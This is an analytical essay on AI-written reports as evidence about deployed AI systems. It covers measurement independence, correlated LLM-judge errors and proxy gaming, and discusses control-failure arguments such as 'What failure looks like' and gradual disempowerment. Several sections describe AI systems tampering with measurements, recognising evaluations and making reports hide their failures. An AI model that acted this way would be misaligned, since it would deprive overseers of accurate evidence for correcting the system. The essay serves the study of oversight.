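# AI-generated reports and statistics as evidence about what AI systems do

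## How institutions learn what their AI systems have done

When an organisation hands decisions to an AI system, its managers stop seeing most of those decisions. They learn how things are going from dashboards, monthly statistics and summaries with recommendations, all written afterwards. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these. Large language models (LLMs) can now write them too. An LLM is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text and that can write, summarize, classify and code. AI-written evidence is any report, summary, dashboard, label or statistic that an AI system produces wholly or mainly and that someone uses to judge how something is going. They may well be using it to judge another AI system.

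*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes leaders who have to make decisions about deploying AI but lack dependable evidence of what the systems do in the places they oversee. The paper also introduces a testing programme meant to supply that evidence, so Schwartz and Waters have a stake in the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reached a similar view in March 2026, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology. Testing before release has become sophisticated, but monitoring of systems already in use is underdeveloped and gets far less money and attention. An LLM that reads every case file and writes up the results each month looks like a cheap way to provide that monitoring.

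### One claim, from event to decision

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a month and lets an AI system, the deciding system, grant or refuse them. A separate AI system, the reporting system, writes a monthly report for the agency's managers. This month's report gives an error rate of 1%, or 1,000 wrong decisions.

One claim comes from a cleaner whose employer pays her every four weeks. She has thirteen paydays a year, so one month has two, and her claim falls in that month. The deciding system adds up both payslips, treats the total as her normal monthly income and refuses her claim. Under the agency's rules, it should have counted only one payslip. Everything later in the chain is supposed to be about this refusal. An LLM can already be involved at this stage, reading the form and payslips, applying the eligibility rules and writing the letter.

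Only a raw record of the event survives. The cleaner's file holds two scanned payslips, one income figure, the letter and a time stamp. A week later she phones to complain, and an LLM summarizes the transcript of the twelve-minute call in one line: "Claimant disputes refusal, decision explained." The summary is accurate, but it omits her mention of two paydays, which was the only clue outside the payslips.

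The reporting system then classifies each file's decision as right or wrong. LLMs have an advantage over people at this step, because an LLM can label all 100,000 files, while a small team of caseworkers might get through a few hundred a month. But the cleaner's file has an income figure above the limit and a refusal that follows from it, so the reporting system labels the decision right, and her case then counts among the 99,000 good ones.

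Turning labels into a statistic is mostly division, but someone has to decide what to divide by, including whether to count withdrawn claims and claims still under appeal. An LLM can make those choices and write the code, and it can do much harder analysis than this. Anthropic, a company that develops LLMs, reports that its "automated alignment researchers", LLM agents that research faults in AI systems, did no better when they started from human ideas than when they started from their own. This is the company's account of its own product, but an LLM's ability to compute a percentage is not in doubt. Schwartz and Waters note that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are false statements that an LLM makes up) is rarely reported with an explanation of what it is a percentage of, for whom it holds or under which conditions. The agency's overall error rate has the same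 limitation. It would still be 1% if the reporting system found errors in 10% of the claims of 5,000 claimants with irregular pay and in about 0.5% of the claims of the other 95,000.

An LLM then writes a summary of the statistic. It can describe the same result as "Decision quality remained high at 99%" or "a thousand people got the wrong answer this month," and it also selects what goes on the first page.

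Finally, the head of the agency reads the summary and decides to extend the deciding system to housing claims. An LLM could recommend that step, or the agency could let software take it whenever the error rate stays below some threshold. paulfchristiano's deliberately speculative *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a much more extreme case, in which automated systems invest in companies based on machine-generated audits and people eventually can no longer properly evaluate the arguments for the investments.

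### What the 1% stands for

Ground truth is the best available determination of what happened, made without relying on the report being checked. To establish it for the cleaner's claim, an experienced caseworker would look at the payslips, call the employer and apply the rules. The result would still be uncertain, because caseworkers sometimes disagree and some rules are vague. At an hour per claim, redoing one month's work would keep more than 600 people busy full time, which is why the agency has a report instead.

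How the 1% relates to ground truth depends on how well the reporting system labels. Let *e* be the true share of wrong decisions, *s* the share of those wrong decisions that the reporting system catches, and *f* the share of right decisions that it labels wrong by mistake. The reported rate *r* is then

*r* = *e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The reported error rate, *r*, is not enough to work out the true error rate, *e*. Suppose *r* is 1% for 100,000 claims. If the reporting system labels every decision correctly (*s* = 1, *f* = 0), *e* is also 1%. But *r* is also 1% if the deciding system gets 4,000 claims wrong and the reporting system catches a quarter of those errors. And *r* is about 1% if only 200 decisions are wrong and the reporting system catches them all but also labels about 800 good decisions as wrong.

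The reported rate is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is harder to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives everyday examples such as test scores for education and step counts for health. He distinguishes proxies that cover only part of what matters from proxies that merely correlate with it. The agency's 1% has both weaknesses. It covers accuracy but not how long people wait or whether they understand their letters, and it counts labels, which correlate with errors only to the extent that the labelling is accurate.

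The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* contrasts proxies with direct measurements of an organisation's inputs and outputs, and claims that direct measurements can't be gamed because they don't stand in for anything else. That seems too strong, since people fudge direct counts too. The contrast is still useful. An error rate from caseworkers who redo claims comes close to a direct measurement, unlike a rate of machine-made labels.

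Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy measure tends to lose its link to the outcome once people or systems optimize for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. The textbook AI Safety Book uses a standard example from Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails to control the rat population. People cut off the tails, and over time the number of rats went up. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe metrics that help improve a system at first, until further optimization becomes useless or harmful.

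Suppose the supplier of the agency's deciding system earns a bonus whenever the reported error rate stays under 1%. Its engineers adjust the system and keep whichever version gets the fewest "wrong" labels. Some versions will do well because they make fewer mistakes, and others because they write tidier files, with one income figure and a confident reason for refusal, so the reporting system detects no errors in them. This can happen without the engineers intending it or knowing which kind of version they have kept.

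Optimizing a proxy does not always make things worse, as a small calculation by Neth shows. Let *x* be accuracy as the report measures it and *y* the help that the agency gives to people who struggle with the form (Neth's own quantities are happiness and beauty). The agency wants to maximize *x* + *y*, and its budget limits 2^*x* + 2^*y* to 20. If an agency starts at *x* = 3, *y* = 3 and pursues *x* alone, it ends at about *x* = 4.25, *y* = 0, and its total falls from 6 to about 4.25. An agency that starts at *x* = 2, *y* = 2 ends at the same point, but its total rises slightly, from 4. The best either could do is about 3.32 of each. So the damage depends on how much the agency was already doing that the report does not measure.

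### The case for muddling through

A correction loop is the cycle in which an institution measures a result, notices a failure and changes the system or the proxy. At the agency, for example, the report might show errors rising among people with irregular pay. A manager would ask why, engineers would find and repair the double-payslip fault, and the next month's report would improve on a poor proxy by giving irregular pay a separate line.

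On an optimistic view, institutions have always coped with imperfect measures, and AI changes little about that. The blog post *How proxies fail* (2013) sets out a practical approach, which is to look at a problem in several ways at once, keep in mind what each measure misses, and watch for gaming. AI might even help, since an automated agency keeps far more complete records than a paper-based one did.

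*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* adds a historical case. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to compute his own diet, and the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, he got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate what common sense suggested. The case supports the optimists because a badly specified goal did no harm. But anyone could see that Dantzig's diet was wrong, while the cleaner's refusal looks exactly like a correct one.

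Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine keeps improving the attributes in its goal at the expense of the others. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, any fixed, incomplete goal eventually makes the person worse off, with no limit on how much worse. Neth objects that the proof works only if the neglected attributes can fall low enough, and that its conditions exclude any scale of value with a floor. He instead assumes that letting some neglected attribute drop to its minimum would leave things worse than they are today. This assumption is easier to accept, and it gives a more modest result, that fully optimizing the incomplete goal leaves things worse than they are today.

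Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person correct the machine at regular intervals. Each time, she sees the state of the world and sets a new goal, keeps the old one or switches the machine off. She can now gain at every step, provided the goal always covers the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world too quickly for her to react.

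This is a very strong formal case for continual correction, but it depends entirely on the person seeing the state of the world, and the model includes no reports. Neth likewise argues that someone who could measure every attribute would hardly need proxies. His fallback is to optimize the best available proxy and stop when things get worse, which requires managers to know only the direction of change. He concedes that even the direction is hard to know, because harm can arrive late and can have other causes.

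The agency's managers rely on the report to decide what to change. Suppose that in March the deciding system gets 1,000 claims wrong and the reporting system catches all of them. In April, after a software update, the deciding system gets 4,000 wrong, but most of the errors are of a kind the reporting system misses, and it again catches 1,000. Both reports give an error rate of 1%, so even attentive, honest managers who are quick to act would not know that errors had increased. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* similarly criticizes adaptive governance, in which regulators keep adjusting as they learn, for assuming that their instruments are reliable enough to guide the adjustments. The essay recommends "double loop learning", a term from the management theorist Chris Argyris, in which an institution whose measure has failed questions the assumptions that made it seem adequate before replacing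 it. This is sensible advice, but an institution can follow it only after noticing the failure.

### Who can look behind the report

How badly a misleading report hurts depends on who is reading it, since some readers can find out a good deal without it.

The firm that supplies the deciding system is best placed to learn what it has done. It has the logs, can rerun any claim, and can pay former caseworkers to redo a few hundred. It might find the payslip fault in an afternoon if someone thought to check four-weekly pay. It knows less about whether the cleaner appealed, or whether facts missing from her file entitled her to the money.

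A regulator sees less of a system's daily operation than the agency using it, but with the right legal powers it can obtain files, compare incomes with tax records and count how often tribunals overturn refusals. Tribunals hear only from people who appeal, though, and people who were overpaid have little reason to. The EU's AI Act provides for serious-incident reports and monitoring after release for high-risk systems, but someone has to notice an incident to report it.

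The cleaner has both payslips and knows when her employer pays her, so she has reliable evidence about her own claim, but she knows nothing about the other 99,999. Her case does not contradict the report, because an error rate of 1% means a thousand people like her. She can appeal, but that may correct her claim without changing the published figure. A newspaper or claimants' group that gathered hundreds of such cases would learn more, but it would not know how many people never came forward.

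The cleaner depends entirely on the report for the overall rate. The regulator also depends on it between inspections, as does the firm whenever it doesn't spend money on checking for itself. Relying on the report would be safer if the reporting system's errors were independent of the deciding system's. In the cleaner's case they were not, because the reporting system reused an income figure that the deciding system had got wrong. When can these readers trust the report to show that the deciding system is failing?

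## What it takes for a measurement to be independent

A measurement is independent if its errors do not vary with the choices or systems that people use it to judge. For example, a report that misses many of the mistakes two systems make can still show which system is worse, provided it misses them at the same rate in both.

Suppose the supplier offers the benefits agency two settings of the deciding system. The agency tries each on 100,000 similar claims and will keep the one with the lower reported error rate. Setting A decides 3% of claims wrongly. The reporting system detects 90% of those errors and raises no false alarms, so it reports 2.7%. Setting B decides 5% wrongly, but the reporting system makes many of the same mistakes as B and detects only 40% of the errors, so it reports 2.0%. The agency picks B, which decides 2,000 more claims wrongly every month than A would.

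| | Setting A | Setting B | Agency picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 3% | 5% | |
| Reported, if detection is 90% in A and 40% in B | 2.7% | 2.0% | B |
| Reported, if detection is 90% in both | 2.7% | 4.5% | A |
| Reported, if detection is 40% in both | 1.2% | 2.0% | A |

In the last row the reporting system misses most of the errors, and the agency still makes the right choice.

Detection rates can differ this much without anyone rigging anything. The reporting system might apply the same rules to every file and catch every error except double payslips, which it always misses. If double payslips make up 10% of A's errors and 60% of B's, the system detects 90% of A's errors and 40% of B's.

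The same point holds when there are false alarms. If the detection rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f* are the same for both settings, the reported rates *r* and the true rates *e* are related by

*r*(B) − *r*(A) = (*s* − *f*) · (*e*(B) − *e*(A))

The report then understates the difference but ranks the settings correctly, as long as the reporting system is more likely to flag a wrong decision than a right one. For error rates like the agency's, a measurement is independent when *s* and *f* each stay the same for every option compared.

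*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives the same result for companies that have an LLM judge their product's answers before and after a change. In its worked example, the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, and the change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If those rates hold for both versions, the judge shows an improvement of 1.7 points. If it passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, it shows a decline of 0.25 points, and testing on more questions makes that figure more precise without correcting it.

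Epidemiologists call this problem "differential" measurement error, meaning that the error in measuring an outcome depends on the treatment a patient really had (Hernán and Cole, *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, 2009). Doctors who suspect that statins damage the liver may watch patients on statins more closely, and will then find more liver damage among them even if the drug is harmless. An independent measurement, as this section uses the term, is close to what Hernán and Cole call nondifferential. They use "independent" more narrowly, for the case where errors in recording the treatment and the outcome are unrelated. They also warn that even nondifferential errors can mislead. Errors in recording who took which dose can sometimes reverse a trend across doses. The agency would run a similar risk if its logs mixed up which setting had decided which claim.

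Hospitals provide a real version of the A/B example. Many report how often surgical patients develop blood clots, as a measure of quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared these rates across 2,786 US hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots found 5.0 per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most found 13.5. Part of that gap may be because doctors order scans when they suspect a clot. But hospitals with the highest quality scores, which also gave preventive treatment slightly more often, had a higher clot rate than those with the lowest scores, 6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000. A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate could easily end up at one whose rate was low because it scanned less often.

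### Five kinds of link

*Methods in causal inference. Part 3* distinguishes errors that one variable causes in the measurement of another from errors that share a cause. This distinction also applies to AI systems.

 

Common ownership is the easiest link to see, because contracts and company registers usually reveal it. The supplier of the system that makes an agency's decisions may also sell the agency its monthly report. The supplier would then decide what counts as an error when the agency compares the supplier's product with a rival's. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes a broader version, in which the people who evaluate AI face the same competitive pressures and incentives as the people who build it.

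The system doing the measuring and the system being measured can also run on the same model, or on models from one family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had several LLMs write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained small "student" models on each set of answers, and asked LLMs to judge the students against each other. They calculated how far a judge's win rate for a student trained on its own or a related model's answers exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges, the excess was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the student's training answers. It was 19% to 22% when a model trained on the judge's answers had written them, 8.9% for a sister model in the same series, and 2.8% for models from different series of one family. Another pair, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, showed almost no excess, so a shared model does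 not always produce a bias. The score also compares judges only with each other, so it doesn't show which of them was right.

A buyer can often learn which LLM a product uses, but most developers do not disclose their training data. An agency could therefore buy two products with different names and never find out that one was trained on the other's output. Li and colleagues found that even the judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer did much better, with 82.4% accuracy, so outsiders may be able to detect some of these links by testing.

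Two systems from unrelated companies can still share a training objective. Suppose one company trains the deciding system to make decisions that claimants do not appeal, and another trains the reporting system to flag decisions that seem likely to end in an appeal. A wrongful refusal then counts as a success for both systems if the claimant gives up. These claimants would do worse the harder engineers tuned a setting to reduce appeals, as with the neglected attributes that Neth discusses, and the reporting system could not detect the errors. Outsiders can learn that the systems share an objective only if the developers disclose their objectives or a contract states them.

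The cleaner's claim is an example of shared input data, because both systems used the same wrong income figure. In the terms of *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, this is an error that one variable causes in the measurement of another. If setting A kept each payslip as a separate entry and setting B recorded only the total, the same reporting system would catch more of A's errors. The public cannot see this, but an inspector with access can trace which fields each system reads and rerun the reporting system on the scanned payslips alone. Schultzberg notes that testing on separate samples makes correlated errors less likely but does not rule them out.

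Finally, developers often adjust LLMs according to people's ratings of their output, and the same people may rate both systems. Suppose the agency's managers rate both the decision letters and the reporting system's labels, and they like short, confident explanations. The deciding system will start to write more of them, and the reporting system will start to accept them, including the ones that explain a wrong refusal. This is probably the hardest link for outsiders to see, because the ratings are kept in internal records and the two systems may have different owners, models and data.

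### Accuracy, impartiality and transparency

A reporting system that detects 40% of errors in both settings is inaccurate but independent. One that detects 98% of A's errors and 90% of B's is not independent, even though it is far more accurate. If the true error rates were 3.0% for A and 3.2% for B, it would report 2.94% and 2.88%, and the agency would again pick the wrong setting.

Accuracy matters more when the agency compares a system with a fixed number. If the agency has promised to keep errors below 2% and the true rate in setting A is 3%, a reporting system that catches 40% of errors in every setting will measure 1.2% for setting A, and setting A will pass.

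Impartiality concerns what the measurer wants. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology recounts how US regulators learned in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted its cars with software that recognized an emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour during it. The regulators had no reason to favour Volkswagen, yet their test understated emissions from its cars more than from those of any manufacturer without such software. A biased measurer can do less damage. For example, a supplier that dishonestly halved every error rate would still rank two of its own settings correctly.

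Transparency makes links easier to find, but it doesn't remove them. Even if the supplier published the reporting system's code, its instructions and every label, the system would still read the wrong income figure. Caseworkers who redid a sample of claims in private and published only the totals might produce an independent measurement, but nobody outside could confirm it.

### A thermometer, an auditor and a reviewer

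Suppose a company that makes heaters also sells a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. A customer can still use it to find out which of two heaters warms a room more, because the error is the same for both. But if the company builds the thermometer into the casing of its own heater, the reading rises whenever that heater runs, and the customer can no longer use it to compare that heater with a rival's. The company supplies the thermometer in both cases, but only in the second does the error depend on which heater is running. A customer can't rely on the thermometer in either position to check whether the room has reached 18 degrees.

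An auditor owned separately from the vendor may still use the vendor's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. Such an audit is therefore a poor way to compare the vendor's system with a competitor's. It may work better for comparing two of the vendor's own settings, if the shared errors affect both equally. Using judges from several companies helps less than the number of judges suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that its ten LLM judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Phoning some employers would make the audit more independent than adding judges would.

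A human reviewer who sees the AI's verdict before the file may not be independent of it, even though the reviewer does not share an owner or a model with the AI and can reject whatever looks wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar arrangement with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. When workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared next to the text, the share was 81% to 87%. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both wrong and missed labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same.

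The themes were open to interpretation and the workers were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for an experienced caseworker checking a sum. Some suggestions may also have improved the workers' labels, but the higher score can't show that because GPT-4 helped write the answer key. If the agency's reviewers checked A's claims without seeing the verdict and B's claims with the verdict on screen, B could look better for that reason alone.

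The agency could have its reviewers decide before they see the AI system's decision. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports that people reading medical scans were less likely to agree with an AI system's advice, right or wrong, if they had to record a provisional view before seeing it. Deciding first makes reviewers more independent but not necessarily more accurate. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes studies of X-ray review in which experts who decided first made less use of AI advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see any LLM output, and cautions that this first estimate is not ground truth. A caseworker who decides first may still not be fully independent, because the income figure they read may have been written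 by the system whose decision they are reviewing.

### How much independence a comparison needs

Detection rates are rarely identical, so independence comes in degrees. How much of it a decision requires depends on how far apart the options are. Without false alarms, the agency's report puts A and B in the right order if

*s*(B) / *s*(A) > *e*(A) / *e*(B)

If A's true error rate is 3% and B's is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.6. A reporting system that catches 90% of A's errors must then catch more than 54% of B's for B to appear worse. If B's true error rate were 3.1%, catching 87% of its errors would not be enough. A crude report can therefore identify a disastrous setting, but choosing between two settings with similar error rates requires almost equal detection rates.

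The same report can also be independent for one comparison but not for another. Suppose two regional offices both use setting B on similar claims. The reporting system will probably miss the same share of errors in each, so it can show which office has more errors, even though it fails at comparing B with A. It may be even worse at comparing the deciding system with human caseworkers, whose mistakes leave different traces in the files.

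To know whether it can trust a particular comparison, the agency needs the detection rate for each option. Schultzberg recommends estimating these rates from human-labelled samples of both. The agency cannot work them out from the report, because a low reported figure can result from either few errors or poor detection.

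## The argument that AI-written evidence disables correction

Pessimists doubt that institutions will pay for enough human checking to know what their reports miss. They expect correction loops to weaken as AI systems write more of what institutions read. Their argument has five premises:

1. Institutions correct the failures that their evidence shows them.
2. AI systems write a growing share of that evidence.
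3. Developers train these systems, and buyers choose them, partly for how readers receive their reports, or the systems share errors with the systems they report on.
4. The reports therefore miss the failures that optimization produces more often than they miss other failures.
5. No other channel reveals those failures in time.

The premises could lead to a weak conclusion, that correction becomes slower and patchier, or to a strong one, that correction stops working. A rough calculation shows how different these are. Suppose the deciding system acquires *a* new faults a month through software updates and changes in the law. The report shows a share *q* of them, which the agency repairs after *t* months. The rest wait *T* months, until a tribunal or a newspaper exposes them. The number of active faults then settles at

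*N* = *a* · (*q*·*t* + (1 − *q*)·*T*)

If two new faults appear each month, and faults shown in the report last one month while the others last twenty (*T*), then about six faults are active at any time when the report shows 90% of them, and 21 when it shows half. The weak conclusion is that a less complete report lets more faults last longer, but their number levels off. The strong conclusion is that the faults pile up without limit. This happens if nothing except the report ever exposes a fault, because *T* then has no limit. The number of active faults grows by one every five months if the report shows 90% of them, and by one every month if it shows half.

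### Where the argument comes from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this failure before LLMs wrote reports for managers. He separates goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, from goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Machine learning helps far more with the first kind because it searches huge numbers of possible strategies for ones that score well. Christiano expects that people will use it on proxies for what they want, and that the proxies will diverge from the outcomes over time. In his examples, police forces bring complaints down by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, and investors are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money is doing good.

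In Christiano's scenario, people for a while notice the problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. Eventually this correction becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error, and these systems pursue some measurable goal of their own. The second part of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but the argument about evidence doesn't depend on it.

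*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a narrower problem, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that an outcome seems to have happened when it hasn't. Its simplest test uses short computer programs in which a robber tries to take a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed list of the contents. In one program the diamond is gone, but the vault contains a rock of equal hardness and the code has overwritten the other two checks, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is safe. The advice in *How proxies fail* to look at a problem in several ways would not help here.

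The researchers gave their detection methods some easy programs, where the measurements were always right, and many harder ones, where some measurements were wrong but weren't labeled as wrong. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On the most realistic of the four tasks, telling whether code that passes its tests really works, the simple baselines did better than the specially designed methods, though none of them did well.

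The researchers built the tampering into the data by hand, so their results concern how hard tampering is to detect, not how often it happens. They thought it very unlikely that the models of 2023 tried to predict how people would test them. Three years later, the essay in Issues in Science and Technology reported direct evidence that the most advanced models can recognize an evaluation and detect its purpose. This removes one reason for thinking that tampering was far off, although a model that recognizes a test won't necessarily falsify its result.

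The essay's central claim is that measurements of AI are not independent of the AI they measure. Developers feed test results back into training, so a model can adapt to a test without any engineer having to understand the test and plan a way around it. Questions from public tests also end up in training data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that this happened with several standard tests when it trained GPT-4. Higher scores then became hard to interpret, because some reflected real improvement and others mostly reflected familiarity with the questions.

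In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the concern to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over the systems they live under through incremental advances in AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. For example, politicians might formally keep making decisions while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. When the paper was discussed on the Alignment Forum, one reader wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

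### Evidence and self-reporting

Institutions often fail to correct problems they can see. Clarke (2020) cites climate change in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*. Scientists had reached a consensus on human-caused emissions in the 1990s, but a power company that gave up fossil fuels would have lost ground to its competitors, and five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU over roughly a decade. If competition and lobbying decide what gets fixed, worse reports may do little extra damage.

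The first premise can survive this objection because it doesn't claim that evidence is enough for correction. The agency might ignore a fault it knows about, but it has to know about a fault to repair it deliberately. Replacing the software may remove an unknown fault by luck. Evidence also affects who wins an argument. Clarke points out that people who think things are going well will have clear figures to cite, while people who think something is wrong may have only a vague sense of it. Climate campaigners had temperature records to cite, whereas claimants with irregular pay would be arguing against a report of 99% accuracy.

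The second premise is partly a forecast. *What failure looks like* gives no figure for the share of evidence that AI systems write, and the share probably differs a great deal between a software company and a coroner's office. It also isn't obvious that AI authorship matters. Firms and public bodies have always reported on themselves, often with an incentive to make themselves look good. Clarke gives an example that didn't depend on AI. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and it affects officers' pay and promotion. Officers responded by under-recording crimes. In one year in New York, the official figures showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. (Clarke's source for this is a podcast.)

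But an officer who records a burglary as lost property knows what they have done and may eventually tell a colleague or a journalist. If software had classified the burglaries, there might have been no such witness. Clarke argues more broadly that tampering is harder to catch in machine-learning systems than in human institutions. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to interpret than people, so replacing staff one by one should make little difference. He added that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another reader answered that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

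Both could be right about the agency. The reporting system's supplier might be able to trace exactly why the system approved the cleaner's refusal, while nobody could trace a tired caseworker's reasoning that way. But the agency's managers can't trace it, and they no longer have a caseworker to ask.

### Whether buyers get accurate reports

People who rely on a report have a reason to want it to be accurate. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson argues that political leaders and heads of AI companies will want truthful AI systems and will presumably be able to get them, so the systems will warn these leaders if they are about to lose power. He sees nothing wrong with relying on AI advice, provided the AI serves the people it advises, and thinks it could be much better than relying on other people.

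A buyer can pay for accuracy only if the buyer can recognize it. If two suppliers' systems report error rates of 1% and 4% on the same claims, the agency's managers can't tell from the figures alone which system is more accurate, but they would rather present the 1% figure to the minister.

Davidson offers a similar reply to his own argument when he tries to make the best case for the view he is criticizing. He imagines that many people come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term dangers but are reliable on anything users can verify. Some providers still sell more truthful systems, but other people deny that these are more truthful and ignore rigorous studies showing that they are.

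The third premise doesn't depend on anyone wanting flattery, though. Even if the agency bought its reporting system from a scrupulous supplier, the reporting system might still reuse the deciding system's income figures.

Economists have studied similar situations for decades as principal-agent problems, in which a "principal" pays an "agent" for work the principal can't fully observe. The economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Agents can earn extra income, known as agency rents, when their principals and rival agents don't see everything they know and do. Hanson expects what principals lose this way to grow roughly in proportion to the value agents produce, so people should still gain as AI improves. He notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest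 losses. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers.

Carlier and Davidson answer in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that principal-agent research hardly covers the case. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that someone can enforce the contract. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't need unusually high agency rents. In it, AI systems would earn ordinary rents, and the main loss would come later, when the accumulated rents gave them more influence over the future than people have.

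A commenter on Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), another reply to Hanson, suggested testing the monarch example historically by comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones. Similar rates would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom between principal and agent does not make principal-agent problems worse. More recently, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applied the principal-agent framework, along with the common law of agency, to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

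Hanson's position partly supports the pessimists. He lists hidden information and noisy information about outcomes among the things that make agents harder to manage. A report that misses errors unevenly makes information about outcomes worse, regardless of how capable the system that wrote it is. On his account, this should lead to somewhat larger losses rather than an apocalypse, which is close to the weak conclusion.

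### Which failures the reports miss

AI reviewers that read every file can also find errors that people miss, such as a rare arithmetic mistake that a small team might not see for years. Roger and colleagues hoped AI systems could help expose tampering too, since a model that predicts measurements accurately may contain information about which ones are false. An agency that missed fewer errors overall might be better off even if the errors it still missed were unusually hard to find.

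Suppose the deciding system makes 4,000 wrong decisions a month and the reporting system catches 2,000 of them. The supplier's engineers then adjust the deciding system, and the number caught falls to 1,000. If the engineers fixed 1,000 of the errors that were being caught, 3,000 wrong decisions remain, and the share caught has fallen from a half to a third. If the change only stopped the reporting system from catching those 1,000 errors, for example by making the files tidier, all 4,000 remain and the share caught has fallen to a quarter. The monthly report looks the same in both cases.

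So the fourth premise can be true even when everyone is honest and claimants are better off, because engineers fix the problems they can see. The pessimists' argument requires a good deal of concealment, and how much there is depends on how hard anyone optimizes against the report. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure. That is plausible for a public test that many developers train their models to pass, but less clear for a monthly report that the supplier never trains on and that doesn't affect anyone's bonus.

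*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises two further objections to Christiano. The first is that machine learning has other weaknesses besides hard-to-measure goals, such as needing large amounts of data and struggling to learn about causes, and one could write a story of failure about any of them. The second is that a lot of machine learning was already in use in late 2019, yet the post's author saw no particular sign of the scenario. One reader replied that the concern about biased algorithms was such a sign, because nobody can measure fairness properly, and that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy. The reader's second point means that the lack of signs in 2019 doesn't count against the scenario, but also that little can until very late.

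The objection about other weaknesses matters less for AI-written reports. A reporting system that had seen too few examples of four-weekly pay would also miss double payslips, and the claimants would lose just as much money. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Documented cases show that AI systems invent or omit findings in their reports, but not that they do so mainly for failures that optimization produces. Testing the fourth premise would require detection rates from before and after a period of optimization, with ground truth for both.

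### Failures that arrive without a dashboard

Real-world consequences can also counter a misleading report. A company that loses money eventually goes bankrupt, whatever its dashboards show. People notice deaths, injured customers sue, and voters throw governments out. Davidson argues that when harms develop slowly, people will understand them much better once they begin and, with AI's help, will be able to respond more effectively than they could in advance. Some harms should also be easy to see in other people's lives. If AI products exploit their users' psychological weaknesses, those users will visibly do badly, and others will prefer to copy people who are doing well.

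This is the best objection to the argument, but these signals differ in what they reveal. Bankruptcy stops a failing company even if nobody has worked out the cause, but it doesn't stop a company whose errors harm only other people, and benefits agencies rarely go bankrupt. Landlords would notice if wrongful refusals put thousands of people behind on their rent, but people fall behind for many reasons. The cleaner can sue only if she suspects that her refusal was wrong, and the letter contains a confident explanation for it. Voters judge a government only every few years, and on everything it has done. A death is hard to hide, but somebody has to classify its cause, and an AI system could do that too.

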